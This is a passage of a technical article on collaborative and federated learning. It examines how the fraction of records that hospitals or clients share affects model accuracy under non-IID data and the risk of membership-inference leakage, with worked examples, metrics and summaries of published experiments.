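# How the Fraction of Data Shared Between Parties Affects Membership Leakage and Accuracy in Collaborative Learning

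## What is shared, who sees it and how membership leakage is scored

In collaborative learning, parties that each hold some of the data jointly train one machine-learning model or several related ones. Suppose three hospitals want a model that judges from a CT scan whether a patient's pancreatic cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. North has the records of 1,500 patients, East has 900 and South has 600. They could each train alone, pool all 3,000 records, or share only some, so each hospital has to decide how many of its records to share. Sharing more usually makes the joint model more accurate, but it also gives other people access to more patients' records. It also changes the risk of membership leakage, which is the risk that someone with access to the model can work out whose records it was trained on.

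Real groups of hospitals face the same choice. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms* covers eleven Austrian hospitals and 29,479 patients. A model trained on all the hospitals' data predicted delirium with an AUROC of 0.855 (the chance that it scores a patient who develops delirium above one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing). Models from single hospitals ranged from 0.633 to 0.829 and were weaker at hospitals with less data. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* takes on the same task as North, East and South. It ranks pooled training first but adds that privacy constraints often make pooling impractical. The paper also claims that its federated method, which leaves the scans where they are, recovers much of the pooled model's performance. On the Berlin test set, however, that method had a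 balanced accuracy of 0.418 against 0.554 for the pooled model, where 0.5 is again guessing.

### Records at home, in one place, or both

Researchers use the term "collaborative learning" loosely. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) reserves it for cases where each party's data stay private to their owner. A wider meaning, any joint training on data that several parties hold, is more useful for comparing degrees of sharing, because the narrower one would exclude a hospital that hands over a tenth of its records. Under the wider meaning, federated learning is the special case in which the parties train locally and exchange model updates but not records.

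The standard recipe is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google with mobile phones in mind. A server keeps the joint model, and one round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model to the parties. With thousands of phones it picks a random fraction of them each round; with three hospitals it would use all three.
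2. Each party trains that model on its own records. It works through them in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It may go through all its records several times.
3. Each party sends the resulting parameters back and keeps the records.
4. The server averages the parameters, weighting each party by its share of all the records, and the next round starts from that average.

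The new model is Σ (n_k/n) θ_k, where θ_k is the parameters from party k, n_k is its number of records and n is the total number of records. North's weight is 1,500/3,000 = 0.5, East's is 0.3 and South's is 0.2. If a parameter is 0.8 in North's model, 0.4 in East's and 0.1 in South's, it is 0.54 in the joint model.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks doesn't work unless the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

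The updates still carry information about the records. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less, but they also note that in a simple word-count model the update reveals exactly which words a user has typed.

In pooled training, the parties copy all their records to one place, and whoever trains the model there holds all the data. Other arrangements share only some of the data. *Hybrid-FL for Wireless Networks* (Yoshida, Nishio and colleagues, 2019) assumes that fewer than 1% of phone users agree to upload their data, perhaps for payment. The server trains on the uploaded records while other users train on their own devices, then averages its model with theirs. In *Clustered Data Sharing for Non-IID Federated Learning over Wireless Networks* (Hu, Teng and colleagues, 2023), some devices pass part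 of their data directly to trusted neighbours. Both papers address non-IID data, meaning data whose distribution differs from party to party, as when one hospital sees mostly advanced tumours.

### Four different fractions

Papers on these mixed arrangements often give a percentage of data "shared", but not always as a percentage of the same thing. Four quantities matter most.

| Symbol | What it measures | In the three-hospital example |
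|---|---|---|
| f, the shared fraction | Records a party hands to others, divided by that party's own records | South hands over 300 of its 600 records: f = 50% |
| β, the pool size | Size of a common pool, divided by the total data of all parties | A pool of 300 against 3,000 records: β = 10% |
| α, the distributed portion | The part of the pool that each party receives | Each hospital gets a random 150 of the 300: α = 50% |
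| w, the withheld fraction | Records a party leaves out of joint training altogether, divided by its own records | East leaves out 180 of its 900 records: w = 20% |

The pool of 300 records could come from every hospital sharing a tenth of its records (150, 90 and 60), which makes f = 10% for all three. Or South could supply all 300, which makes f = 50% for South and 0 for the others. β is 10% either way, but South shares five times as many of its patients' records in the second case.

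β and α come from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, and their own numbers show how much the denominator matters. They split 40,000 small photographs among ten clients, 4,000 each, with every client holding only one class of picture. A pool with β = 10% contains 4,000 photographs, and with α = 50% each client receives 2,000 of them. They describe this, correctly, as each client receiving 5% of the total data. For the client it is half as many pictures as it already had, and a third of its new training set. Zhao and colleagues also note that their pool is separate from the clients' data and so not privacy-sensitive. That reassurance disappears if hospitals build the pool out of their own patients.

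The withheld fraction w is the share of its data that a party keeps out of joint training, whereas the other fractions concern records it hands over. Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2017), in *Together or Alone*, call it "suppression" and study it with two companies that jointly train a recommendation system. A company uses all its data in the joint training when w = 0 and trains alone when w = 1. The withheld part stays fully protected even if the partner reconstructs the rest from the model. Plain federated learning has f = 0 and w = 0. A hospital can also both hand over and withhold records, for instance by handing over 10%, withholding 20% and training locally on the remaining 70%.

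The same literature uses other fractions, such as the four below, that cannot be converted into f without more information. McMahan and colleagues use C for the share of clients that take part in a round. The 1% in Yoshida and colleagues' work is the share of people who permit an upload, and a person may permit it for all their data. *FedPix* (2026) varies ρ, the proportion of each category's data that a client retains for training. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) tests a system where a party sends only a fraction of its gradients, the numbers that make up an update.

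### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a record tries to determine whether it was in a model's training data. The attack is possible because training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on the training records, so the model tends to do better on those than on new ones. Suppose the lymph-node model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for a scan from its training set and 0.70 for a new scan of similar difficulty. The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.01 for the training scan and 0.36 for the new one. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold.

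Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a more elaborate method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained imitation models on data whose membership they knew, then trained a classifier to recognise how outputs differ between members and non-members. The attack required only query access to the target model. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, its median accuracy was 94% for those built with Google's service as it then was and 74% for those built with Amazon's. On Texas hospital discharge data, its accuracy exceeded 70%.

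Membership leakage usually comes from overfitting, a large gap between performance on training data and on new data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, showed that overfitting is enough to make the attack work but isn't necessary, because somebody who tampers with the training algorithm can produce a model that generalises almost as well and still reveals membership. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that small hospital cohorts often lead to heavy memorisation, which makes such models more vulnerable than models trained on millions of records. South has 600 patients, so it has reason to worry about a model it trains alone.

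Someone who runs this attack must already have the person's record, but can still learn whether it was in the training set. In the lymph-node case, membership reveals a diagnosis, because every patient in the training set has pancreatic cancer, while a person's scan or clinical data could exist for other reasons. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a story about Alice, a former patient of a cancer centre, and Bob, who is considering her for a job. Bob enters Alice's health information into the centre's public prediction service, concludes from the output that she was a patient there, and hires somebody else with lower expected healthcare costs.

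When several hospitals train a model together, an attack can also reveal which hospital a patient's record came from, which can hint at where the patient lives. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls these source-level attacks and separates them from record-level attacks, which test whether a record was anywhere in the joint training data. *United We Defend* (2026) defines membership as membership in one client's dataset, and adds that clients with low-risk or public data may not need the protection that others do.

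### Who is in a position to look

How much anybody can learn depends on what they get to see, and four observers matter here.

The recipient of shared records can see them directly, so it does not need to infer membership. In Hybrid-FL the recipient is the server, and in the scheme of Hu and colleagues it is a neighbouring device. *Exploring the limits of localization* describes a network of 31 hospitals in which each site sends a coordinating centre a limited data set whose only remaining protected health information is dates and extremes of age. This makes it harder to identify the person behind a record, but the centre still has the records.

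Another party in the training receives the joint model every round. It can subtract last round's model and its own contribution from this round's model, which leaves the combined updates of the other parties. Melis and colleagues built their attacks on this subtraction. One participant could tell whether a specific location profile was in the others' training data with 0.99 precision and perfect recall. With two hospitals, the remainder is the other hospital's update. With three, it is a blend of two updates, so the attacker may detect a patient without being able to tell which hospital the record came from.

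The server in federated averaging receives each party's update separately, so it can link what it learns to a specific party. Bai and colleagues consider the server a more powerful attacker than any of the parties, partly because it can also manipulate the model it sends them. Secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, hides each party's update from the server.

An outsider has only the finished model, either its parameters or the ability to send it queries. *SoK* (2026), a review of cryptographic collaborative learning, points out that using cryptography to hide the inputs during training leaves the trained model open to membership inference. The parties therefore also need differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record can change the result much. Eavesdroppers who intercept messages between the hospitals and the server have a level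 of access somewhere between that of an outsider and that of the server.

Any insider may also cheat. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning*, distinguish semi-honest participants, who follow the protocol and infer what they can, from malicious ones, who alter messages. Bai and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker raises the joint model's loss on a target record and waits. If the record belongs to an honest party, that party's next round of training lowers the loss again.

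The roles can also overlap. If South gives East 300 records and the two keep training together, East is both a recipient and a fellow party. Truex and colleagues rank attackers by what they know about the training data, and the strongest kind has a leaked portion of it. East now has such a portion of South's data and can use it to build a better attack on the records South did not share.

### Three ways to score an attack

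*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the game researchers use to measure leakage. They train a model, pick a record at random from either the training set or fresh data, and have the attacker say which it came from. They repeat this on many records and score the attacker, commonly in one of three ways. Attack accuracy is the share of correct guesses on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members. AUROC is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is the share of members the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, typically 0.1% or fewer.

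Suppose two attacks are each run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The pinpoint attack identifies 100 members with certainty and no false positives, but it can't distinguish the other 900 members from the non-members. The broad attack gives a high score to 550 members and 450 non-members, and a low score to the rest.

| | Pinpoint attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 100 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 |
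| Non-members flagged | 0 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 |
| Attack accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | about 10% | about 0.12% |

The pinpoint attack has an accuracy of (100 + 1,000)/2,000 = 0.55, because it is also right about the 1,000 non-members, which it doesn't flag. The broad attack's accuracy is (550 + 550)/2,000, which is also 0.55. The pinpoint attack's AUROC is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, because it identifies a tenth of the members with certainty and the rest outscore a random non-member half the time. The broad attack has the same AUROC if ties count as half. In the last row, the attacker may flag only one of the 1,000 non-members. The broad attack gives high scores to 550 members and 450 non-members, so it catches about 1.2 members before it flags a non-member.

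If Bob screens 10,000 applicants, 100 of them former patients of the cancer centre, the broad attack flags 55 of those patients along with 4,455 people who were never treated there. The pinpoint attack flags ten patients and nobody else.

This also happens with real attacks. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss-threshold attack on an image classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack scored 60% but found 0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, 48% of its "member" guesses were correct. Carlini and colleagues argue for reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate instead of average scores, and newer work has largely followed. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats that rate as a primary metric and reports the area under the full curve only as a supplement. Older papers need careful reading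 because their measures differ. Yeom and colleagues report "membership advantage", the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which equals twice the accuracy minus one (10% for both attacks above). Truex and colleagues warn that "accuracy" sometimes means precision, the share of flagged records that are members. By that measure the pinpoint attack scores 100% and the broad one 55%.

Attack accuracy is estimated from a finite test, so it has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/N), where a is the accuracy and N the number of records tested. For a = 0.55 and N = 2,000 the standard error is 0.011, so the true accuracy probably lies between 53% and 57%. With N = 200 it is 0.035, which is too large to distinguish a 55% attack from guessing. Comparing two values of f is harder because both measurements have error. For two separate tests of 2,000 records, the standard error of the difference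 is about 0.016, so a fall from 55% to 53% could easily be noise. The formula also assumes a fixed model, but retraining with a different random seed would change the accuracy too. The low-false-positive score needs even more data, because 0.1% of 1,000 non-members is one record.

### Shared records and kept records

When South shares a fraction f of its records, its patients fall into two groups. The recipient has the shared records. South keeps the rest and may still train on them, but anyone else can learn about them only by inference. The two groups face different risks, which can move in opposite directions as f grows.

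Suppose, using invented figures, that at f = 0 East can identify 10% of South's 600 patients with almost no false positives, which is 60 people. South then gives East 300 of its records. The joint model improves and fits each remaining record less closely, so East's success rate on the records South kept drops to 4%, or 12 of 300. Leakage measured on the kept records has fallen by more than half, but East can now list 312 of South's patients instead of 60. For an outsider who has only the finished model, the 300 shared records are training records like any others, and the risk that this person identifies any of the 600 patients may have gone down.

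We have to measure whether the rate on kept records falls as sharing increases, because a better-fitted model pushes it down but East's genuine South records could push it up. Measuring it also gets harder as sharing increases, because there are fewer kept records to test. At f = 50%, South keeps 300 records, enough for a balanced test of 600 records with a standard error of about 0.02. At f = 90%, it keeps 60, the standard error is about 0.045, and an attack accuracy of 55% is only about one standard error above guessing.

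## Why sharing more data improves accuracy, and where the gain levels off

Parties share records mostly to get a more accurate model, and how much they gain depends on how different their data are. If North, East and South treat similar patients, federated averaging comes close to the accuracy of a model trained on the pooled records, so sharing adds little. If South sees mostly patients whose cancer has spread and East mostly patients whose cancer hasn't, the averaged model can be far less accurate than the pooled one, and sharing a fairly small number of records recovers much of the lost accuracy. The experiments that established this, by Zhao and colleagues and later researchers, measured accuracy but not membership leakage.

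### How different data pull the local models apart

If the three hospitals averaged their models right after the first batch of a round, the result would on average match one step of pooled training, because the weighted mean of their gradients is the gradient on all the records together.

In practice, each hospital takes dozens or hundreds of steps before the server averages the models. From the second step on, the hospital's own records have already shifted the parameters it starts from. South can cut its error quickly by predicting spread for nearly everybody, and East by predicting no spread for nearly everybody, so the two models move in different directions. Their average differs from the model that batches containing both kinds of patient would have produced, and the next round starts from that average.

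Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, attribute most of the accuracy that federated learning loses on such data to this drift, known as weight divergence. To measure it, Zhao and colleagues train one network by federated averaging and another on the pooled data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary way of training in small batches. Both networks start from the same parameters, and the measure is the relative distance between the parameters they end up with:

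weight divergence = ‖w_FedAvg − w_SGD‖ / ‖w_SGD‖

The experiments used handwritten digits, recordings of ten spoken keywords, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. In each experiment, the training data was split evenly among ten clients. On CIFAR-10, federated averaging reached 80.83% accuracy when every client held a random sample, against 81.51% for pooled training. Accuracy fell to 67.00% with two classes per client and 43.85% with one. In every layer of the network, the divergence was smallest with random samples, larger with two classes per client, and largest with one.

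Starting from a good model doesn't solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained a network on pooled data and then continued with federated averaging on clients that each held data from only one class, its accuracy fell to 61.72%.

### Earth mover's distance

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the divergence. Let D_m be the distance between the federated and the pooled parameters after the m-th average, T the number of steps each client takes between averages, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. Then

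D_m ≤ Σ_k (n_k/n) (a_k)^T D_{m−1} + η Σ_k (n_k/n) EMD_k Σ_{j=1…T−1} (a_k)^j g

Here g is the largest gradient that any single class produces, and a_k is a number slightly above 1 that grows with the learning rate and with how sharply the gradients change as the parameters move. The first term carries over the distance from the previous round and can only amplify it. The second term is the new drift, and it is proportional to EMD_k, the earth mover's distance between client k's class mix and the population's:

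EMD_k = Σ_i |p_k(i) − p(i)|

where p_k(i) is the share of class i in the client's data and p(i) its share in everybody's data. If T = 1, the last sum in the bound is empty and the new drift is zero, which matches the argument about averaging after the first step. The proof assumes that the training data represent the population perfectly, so it covers the effect of a bad class mix but not the benefit of having more records.

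With ten equally common classes, a client that holds only one class has an EMD of |1 − 0.1| + 9 × |0 − 0.1| = 1.8, the maximum. A client with two classes in equal parts has an EMD of 1.6. For C equally common classes, the maximum is 2(1 − 1/C), so it is 1 for a yes/no question like the hospitals'. An EMD of 0.9 is therefore moderate for the photographs but close to the maximum for the hospitals.

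Zhao and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on EMD by building clients with eight different EMD values, arranging the data in five ways for each value, and averaging the results.

| EMD | Digits | Photographs | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.36 | 98.6% | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| 0.72 | 98.5% | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| 1.08 | 98.4% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| 1.44 | 98.0% | 73.8% | 79.8% |
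| 1.62 | 97.6% | 69.1% | 75.7% |
| 1.764 | 96.2% | 54.4% | 58.3% |
| 1.8 | 92.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% |

As EMD rises, accuracy changes little at first and then drops sharply. At an EMD of 1.764, 98.2% of a client's photographs come from one class, so a client with 5,000 photographs has only 90 from other classes. Removing those 90, the last step in the table, lowers accuracy by about ten points, while raising EMD from 0 to 1.08 lowers it by less than three.

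Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, found a similar pattern with 30 clients, a different network and a different measure of skew, the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Federated averaging on CIFAR-10 scored 66.1% at a distance of 0, 65.9% at 0.25, 63.4% at 0.5, 58.9% at 0.75 and 43.2% at 0.9. The flat stretch doesn't appear on every dataset. On a forest-cover dataset in which some classes are much rarer than others, accuracy had already dropped from 95.0% to 84.9% at a distance of 0.5.

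### What a shared pool wins back

If accuracy collapses only near the maximum EMD, a small reduction in EMD should recover most of the lost accuracy. To test this, Zhao and colleagues divided 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs among ten clients, each holding a single class, and set aside the other 10,000. From those 10,000 they drew class-balanced pools of different sizes, from β = 2.5% (1,000 photographs) to β = 25% (all 10,000).

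In the first experiment, every client added the whole pool to its own data and training started from scratch. Accuracy rose from 44% without sharing to 74.12% at a pool size of β = 10%, and peaked at 78.72%. In the second experiment, a warm-up model was trained on the pool alone to about 60% accuracy, and each client then received that model and a random portion α of the pool. Accuracy climbed quickly at low α but changed by less than one point between α = 50% and α = 100%. It peaked at 73.12% for the 10% pool and 77.08% for the 20% pool.

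The effect on EMD follows from simple arithmetic. With K equal clients and n client records in total, each client holds n/K records and receives αβn from the pool, which is αβK times what it already had. Its class mix becomes (p_k + αβK·p)/(1 + αβK), so the difference from the population shrinks by the same factor everywhere:

EMD after sharing = EMD₀/(1 + αβK)

For α = 50%, β = 10% and K = 10, αβK is 0.5 and the EMD falls from 1.8 to 1.2.

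In this setting, Zhao and colleagues also reported a gain of about 30% from only 5% shared data, which other papers still repeat as a rule of thumb. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points, from 44% to about 74%. The 5% is the amount each client received, half as much data as it already held, and the shared pool was 10%. *FedReplay* (2025), which proposes sharing image features instead of images, misdescribes this as sharing 5% of the global dataset among all clients.

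The 5% figure doesn't apply to other numbers of clients either, because the formula depends on K, the number of clients. With three clients, receiving 5% of the total data adds only 15% to what each client holds, and the EMD falls from 1.8 to 1.57. With 100 clients, the same 5% is five times what each client holds, and the EMD falls to 0.3.

### Why the observed gain falls short

To check the explanation, we can compute the EMD for each sharing setting and estimate the matching accuracy by interpolating between rows of the EMD results for photographs. We can then compare these estimates with the accuracy Zhao and colleagues observed.

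| β | α | Photographs each client received | EMD after sharing | Accuracy expected from EMD | Accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 1.8 | 44.0% | 44% |
| 10% | 50% | 2,000 | 1.2 | 76.7% | 72–73% (warm-up) |
| 10% | 100% | 4,000 | 0.9 | 79.2% | 74.12% (73.12% with warm-up) |
| 20% | 50% | 4,000 | 0.9 | 79.2% | 76–77% (warm-up) |
| 20% | 100% | 8,000 | 0.6 | 80.4% | 77.08% (warm-up) |
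| 25% | 100% | 10,000 | 0.51 | 80.6% | 78.72% |

EMD predicts the big jump in accuracy and the flattening after it, but it overestimates accuracy by about five points at β = 10% and two points at β = 25%. Part of the gap may come from training time, since the EMD experiments ran for 500 rounds and the sharing experiments for 300. The more interesting difference is that each photograph in the EMD experiments belonged to exactly one client, so a client's pictures of other classes were different from every other client's. In the sharing experiments, all ten clients received copies from the same pool.

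Mai, La and Zhang (2022), in *Federated Learning with Server Learning*, worked out what the copies do. If N clients each add a pool of n₀ records to their own data, they are minimising

F + (N·n₀/n) f₀

up to a constant factor, where F is the average loss on the clients' own n records and f₀ the average loss on the pool. With ten clients, 40,000 client photographs and a pool of 4,000, the weight N·n₀/n is 1. The loss on the 4,000 pool photographs then counts as much as the loss on the other 40,000, and each pool photograph counts ten times as much as a client's own. A model can fit a small pool too closely under those conditions, and a larger pool makes this less likely.

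Two rows of the table support this explanation. Each client receives 4,000 photographs and has an EMD of 0.9 both with β = 10% and α = 100% and with β = 20% and α = 50%. When training starts from a warm-up model, accuracy is at least three points higher with the larger pool. The clients' class mixes are the same in both cases, but with the larger pool they receive 8,000 different shared photographs between them instead of 4,000.

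The 30-point gain looks smaller when compared with Zhao and colleagues' warm-up model, which was trained only on the pool and reached about 60%. Federated averaging on one-class clients without sharing reached 44%, so the clients would have done better to train on the pool alone than on their own 40,000 photographs. Combining the pool with the clients' data adds about 13 or 14 points over training on the pool alone.

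### Diminishing returns

Each additional batch of shared records improves accuracy less than the one before, for two reasons. First, EMD falls more slowly. In Zhao and colleagues' setting, the first 2,000 photographs per client lower it from 1.8 to 1.2, the next 2,000 to 0.9, and the next 2,000 to 0.72. Second, the same reduction in EMD raises accuracy less when EMD is already low. As a result, expected accuracy rises from 44% to 76.7% with the first batch, 79.2% with the second, and 80.2% with the third.

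A larger pool also represents the population better, but this benefit shrinks too. For a random pool drawn from the clients' data, Mai and colleagues give the expected squared error of the pool's gradient as

(n/n₀ − 1) σ²/(n − 1)

where σ² measures how much the gradient varies between records. With n = 40,000, enlarging the pool from 1,000 to 4,000 records removes about three quarters of the error. Going from 4,000 to 10,000 removes two thirds of the remainder, which is a much smaller amount.

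Bian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Hybrid Federated Learning Convergence under Partial Participation*, reach a similar conclusion for a server that trains on its own small dataset between rounds. Their bound on how close the training gets to a solution has six terms, and only one shrinks as the server's dataset grows, in inverse proportion to its size. The terms for the differences between clients don't depend on the size of that dataset, so they dominate once it is large enough. This gives a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to level off, although the bound is on gradients and doesn't predict accuracy directly.

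### A better mix or more data

Receiving records gives a party both a better class mix and a larger training set. Jazi and Ben-Gal (2025), in *Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning with Trusted Data Sharing for Non-IID Mitigation*, tried to separate these two effects. They used ten clients and no server. Before training, each client sends a fraction of its records to each peer it is connected to, and it later averages its model with theirs.

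Every client starts with 1,000 records from classes that no other client has. After the exchange, it adds new records until it holds 6,000, whatever the sharing level, so a client that receives more records from its peers adds fewer new ones. Without sharing, each client also ends up with 6,000 records, and the clients hold more distinct records in total. If sharing still improves accuracy, the reason must be the mix of classes each client holds.

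The experiments compared sharing levels of 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The models were logistic regression, a small network with two hidden layers, and two image networks, LeNet-5 and the much deeper DenseNet-121. Each experiment ran for 100 training rounds and was repeated ten times.

Sharing 20% of the data improved accuracy substantially for every model and dataset. Sharing more added only a little, especially after the first 40 rounds. The boost was largest in the harder cases, such as DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. FedProx, a version of federated averaging that penalises clients for moving far from the joint model, helped only marginally. Jazi and Ben-Gal conclude that sharing 20% to 40% is enough for near-optimal improvements. They give learning curves but no table of final accuracies, so it's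 hard to say how many points separate 20% from 100%.

Two details make the result weaker than it sounds. First, ten clients with 6,000 distinct records each would need 60,000 records. MNIST has that many training images, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have only 50,000 each, so the control for dataset size can't have worked exactly as described on those two. Second, the 20% figure understates how much data a client shares. Each peer receives 20% of the client's first 1,000 records, and the algorithm draws a new random sample for each peer. With five peers, about 67% of those records (1 − 0.8⁵) would reach at least one other client.

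Extra data probably accounts for part of the gain in some experiments. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, repeated Zhao and colleagues' approach with adversarial training, in which the model also trains on images altered to fool it. With two classes per client, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 26.67% without sharing to 70.09% at a setting they call 40% data sharing. Accuracy was 66.23% when every client had a balanced sample and nobody shared data. Better class balance can't explain a result above the balanced case, but larger local training sets might, since every client trained on the shared images as well as its own.

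### Sending records only to the server

The parties can keep the pool on a server instead of sending it to everyone. In Hybrid-FL, Yoshida and colleagues leave the clients' data unchanged and add the server as a participant with a balanced dataset. They simulated 1,000 phones with 100 to 1,000 images each, of which 10 phones (1%) allowed uploads. When phones typically had images from about two classes, Hybrid-FL was 13.5% more accurate on CIFAR-10 than FedCS, the same kind of system without uploads, and 12.5% more accurate on pictures of clothing.

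Not all of that gain came from the uploaded images, because the best version of Hybrid-FL also changed which phones take part in each round. FedCS picks the phones that finish fastest, while the best version of Hybrid-FL also favours phones that balance the classes. Yoshida and colleagues' results for phones with about four classes separate the two changes. FedCS reached 70.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding uploads while still picking the fastest phones raised this to 72.1–73.1%, and picking for balance as well raised it to 75.0–75.6%. The uploads alone added 1.4 to 2.4 points, and the change in selection added at least as much, although it also gave the server about 10% more uploaded data.

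At this upload level, a server that trained only on uploaded images did worst on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy rose as more people uploaded, and Yoshida and colleagues expect it to overtake Hybrid-FL once enough do, which would leave no reason to use federated learning.

Mai and colleagues argue from their formula that sharing the pool with clients is unnecessary, because the server can add the same loss f₀ by training on the pool itself after each averaging step. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and a pool of 500 photographs (1% of the training data), and on handwritten letters and digits with 45 clients and a pool of 225 images (0.21%). Sharing the pool with clients improved accuracy considerably when they held few classes, but training on it at the server gave higher accuracy and converged faster. Training at the server also helps privacy because only one recipient gets the records.

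The server can also choose how much weight to give the pool. In ordinary sharing, the number of clients and the pool's size determine this weight. If the pool's class mix is far from that of the clients' combined data, training on it can push the model away from a good solution. This risk is greatest late in training, when the model is already close to one.

### Intensive care records

Photographs with one class per client are an artificial case. In *LoAdaBoost*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2018) tested the same kind of sharing on intensive care patients, predicting death from the drugs prescribed in the first 48 hours. They took 27,000 patients from MIMIC-III, a database from one large American hospital, sorted them by age group and sex, and split them into 90 clients of 300. The shared pools came from another 3,000 patients.

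| β | α | Records each client received | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 27 | 0.784 |
| 1% | 20% | 54 | 0.795 |
| 2% | 10% | 54 | 0.791 |
| 1% | 30% | 81 | 0.817 |
| 3% | 10% | 81 | 0.803 |

These results are for plain federated averaging with a shared pool. The paper's own method, which gives extra training to clients with a high loss, did slightly better throughout. Accuracy kept rising over this range. We would expect this from the formula because the shared amounts are small, since 81 records add only 27% to a client's 300.

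Other parts of the result are harder to explain. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the patients so that all clients had a similar mix, the AUROC without sharing was 0.789, and most of the results with sharing were higher. A better mix therefore doesn't obviously explain the gain, and neither does more data, since the pools added at most 3% to the number of distinct patients. For the same number of records per client, a larger portion of a smaller pool also did better than a smaller portion of a larger one, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found with photographs.

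The second dataset, eICU, contains patients from many American hospitals, so each client could be a real hospital. With 30 hospitals of 300 patients each, federated averaging reached an AUROC of 0.651 without sharing. The AUROC fell to 0.625 when each hospital received nine patients from a shared pool of 90. Shuffling the patients among the hospitals gave a still lower AUROC of 0.569.

A pool of 90 patients could easily be unrepresentative. About 5% of the eICU patients died, so a random pool of that size would contain four or five deaths, and a typical hospital would receive none or one. If all the repeats used the same 90 patients, an unlucky draw would have affected every repeat. Huang and colleagues conclude that sharing is unnecessary when the natural split works better than a shuffled one, but do not settle why this happens with some medical data.

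### When sharing adds little

Sharing data can normally raise accuracy by at most the gap between the federated and the pooled model. When the clients' data are already alike, that gap can be tiny, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where it was 0.7 points on the photographs. Jimenez and colleagues found gaps of 0.2 points on pictures of clothing and 0.7 on forest-cover data, but 4.4 on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on heart recordings. Mai and colleagues found that when every client had all classes, sharing a pool left the final accuracy about the same.

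Some differences between parties affect accuracy much less than differences in class mix. Jimenez and colleagues varied the input features across clients without changing the class mix, and accuracy on their two image datasets barely changed. When they gave clients very different amounts of data, federated averaging did about as well or better in most cases. So North having two and a half times as many patients as South is not, by itself, a reason to share data.

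Sharing also adds little when the task is easy or the skew is moderate. On the handwritten digits, even one-class clients lost only about six points of accuracy, so sharing could recover little. On the photographs, a client with an EMD of 1.08 could gain at most three points from perfectly mixed data. Few hospitals have patients of only one kind, so most are unlikely to gain 30 points.

The more data a party has, the more shared records it needs to change its mix. When a client with n_k records receives s balanced ones, its EMD is divided by 1 + s/n_k. Suppose half of all patients have cancer that has spread, but 80% of South's do, and South receives 150 balanced records from outside. The share of patients with spread cancer in its training data falls from 80% to 74%. If North had the same skew and received the same 150 records, its share would fall only to 77%. To halve its EMD, a hospital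 must receive as many balanced records as it already holds, which is 600 for South and 1,500 for North.

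## What the shared records themselves reveal

If North and East supply the 600 balanced records that South would need to halve its EMD, South will hold those patients' scans and diagnoses. It will also know, without attacking a model, that each patient was in North's or East's data. The same goes for any real records in a coreset, a small weighted set of points that stands in for a larger dataset.

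### Releasing each record with probability f

Suppose South goes through its 600 patients and sends each record to East, unaltered, with probability f. Lecture notes from McMaster University use a release of this kind as a teaching example and call it "Name-and-Shame". The usual yardstick for it is differential privacy. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set A of possible outputs,

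P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

With a small ε and δ = 0, every output is almost as likely without a given person's data as with it. A positive δ allows exceptions.

Let D contain the record of one patient, Anna, and let D′ be the same data without her. Write a for the probability that the release from D′ falls in A, and b for the probability that it does so once Anna's record is added to it. South includes Anna with probability f, whatever it does with the others, so

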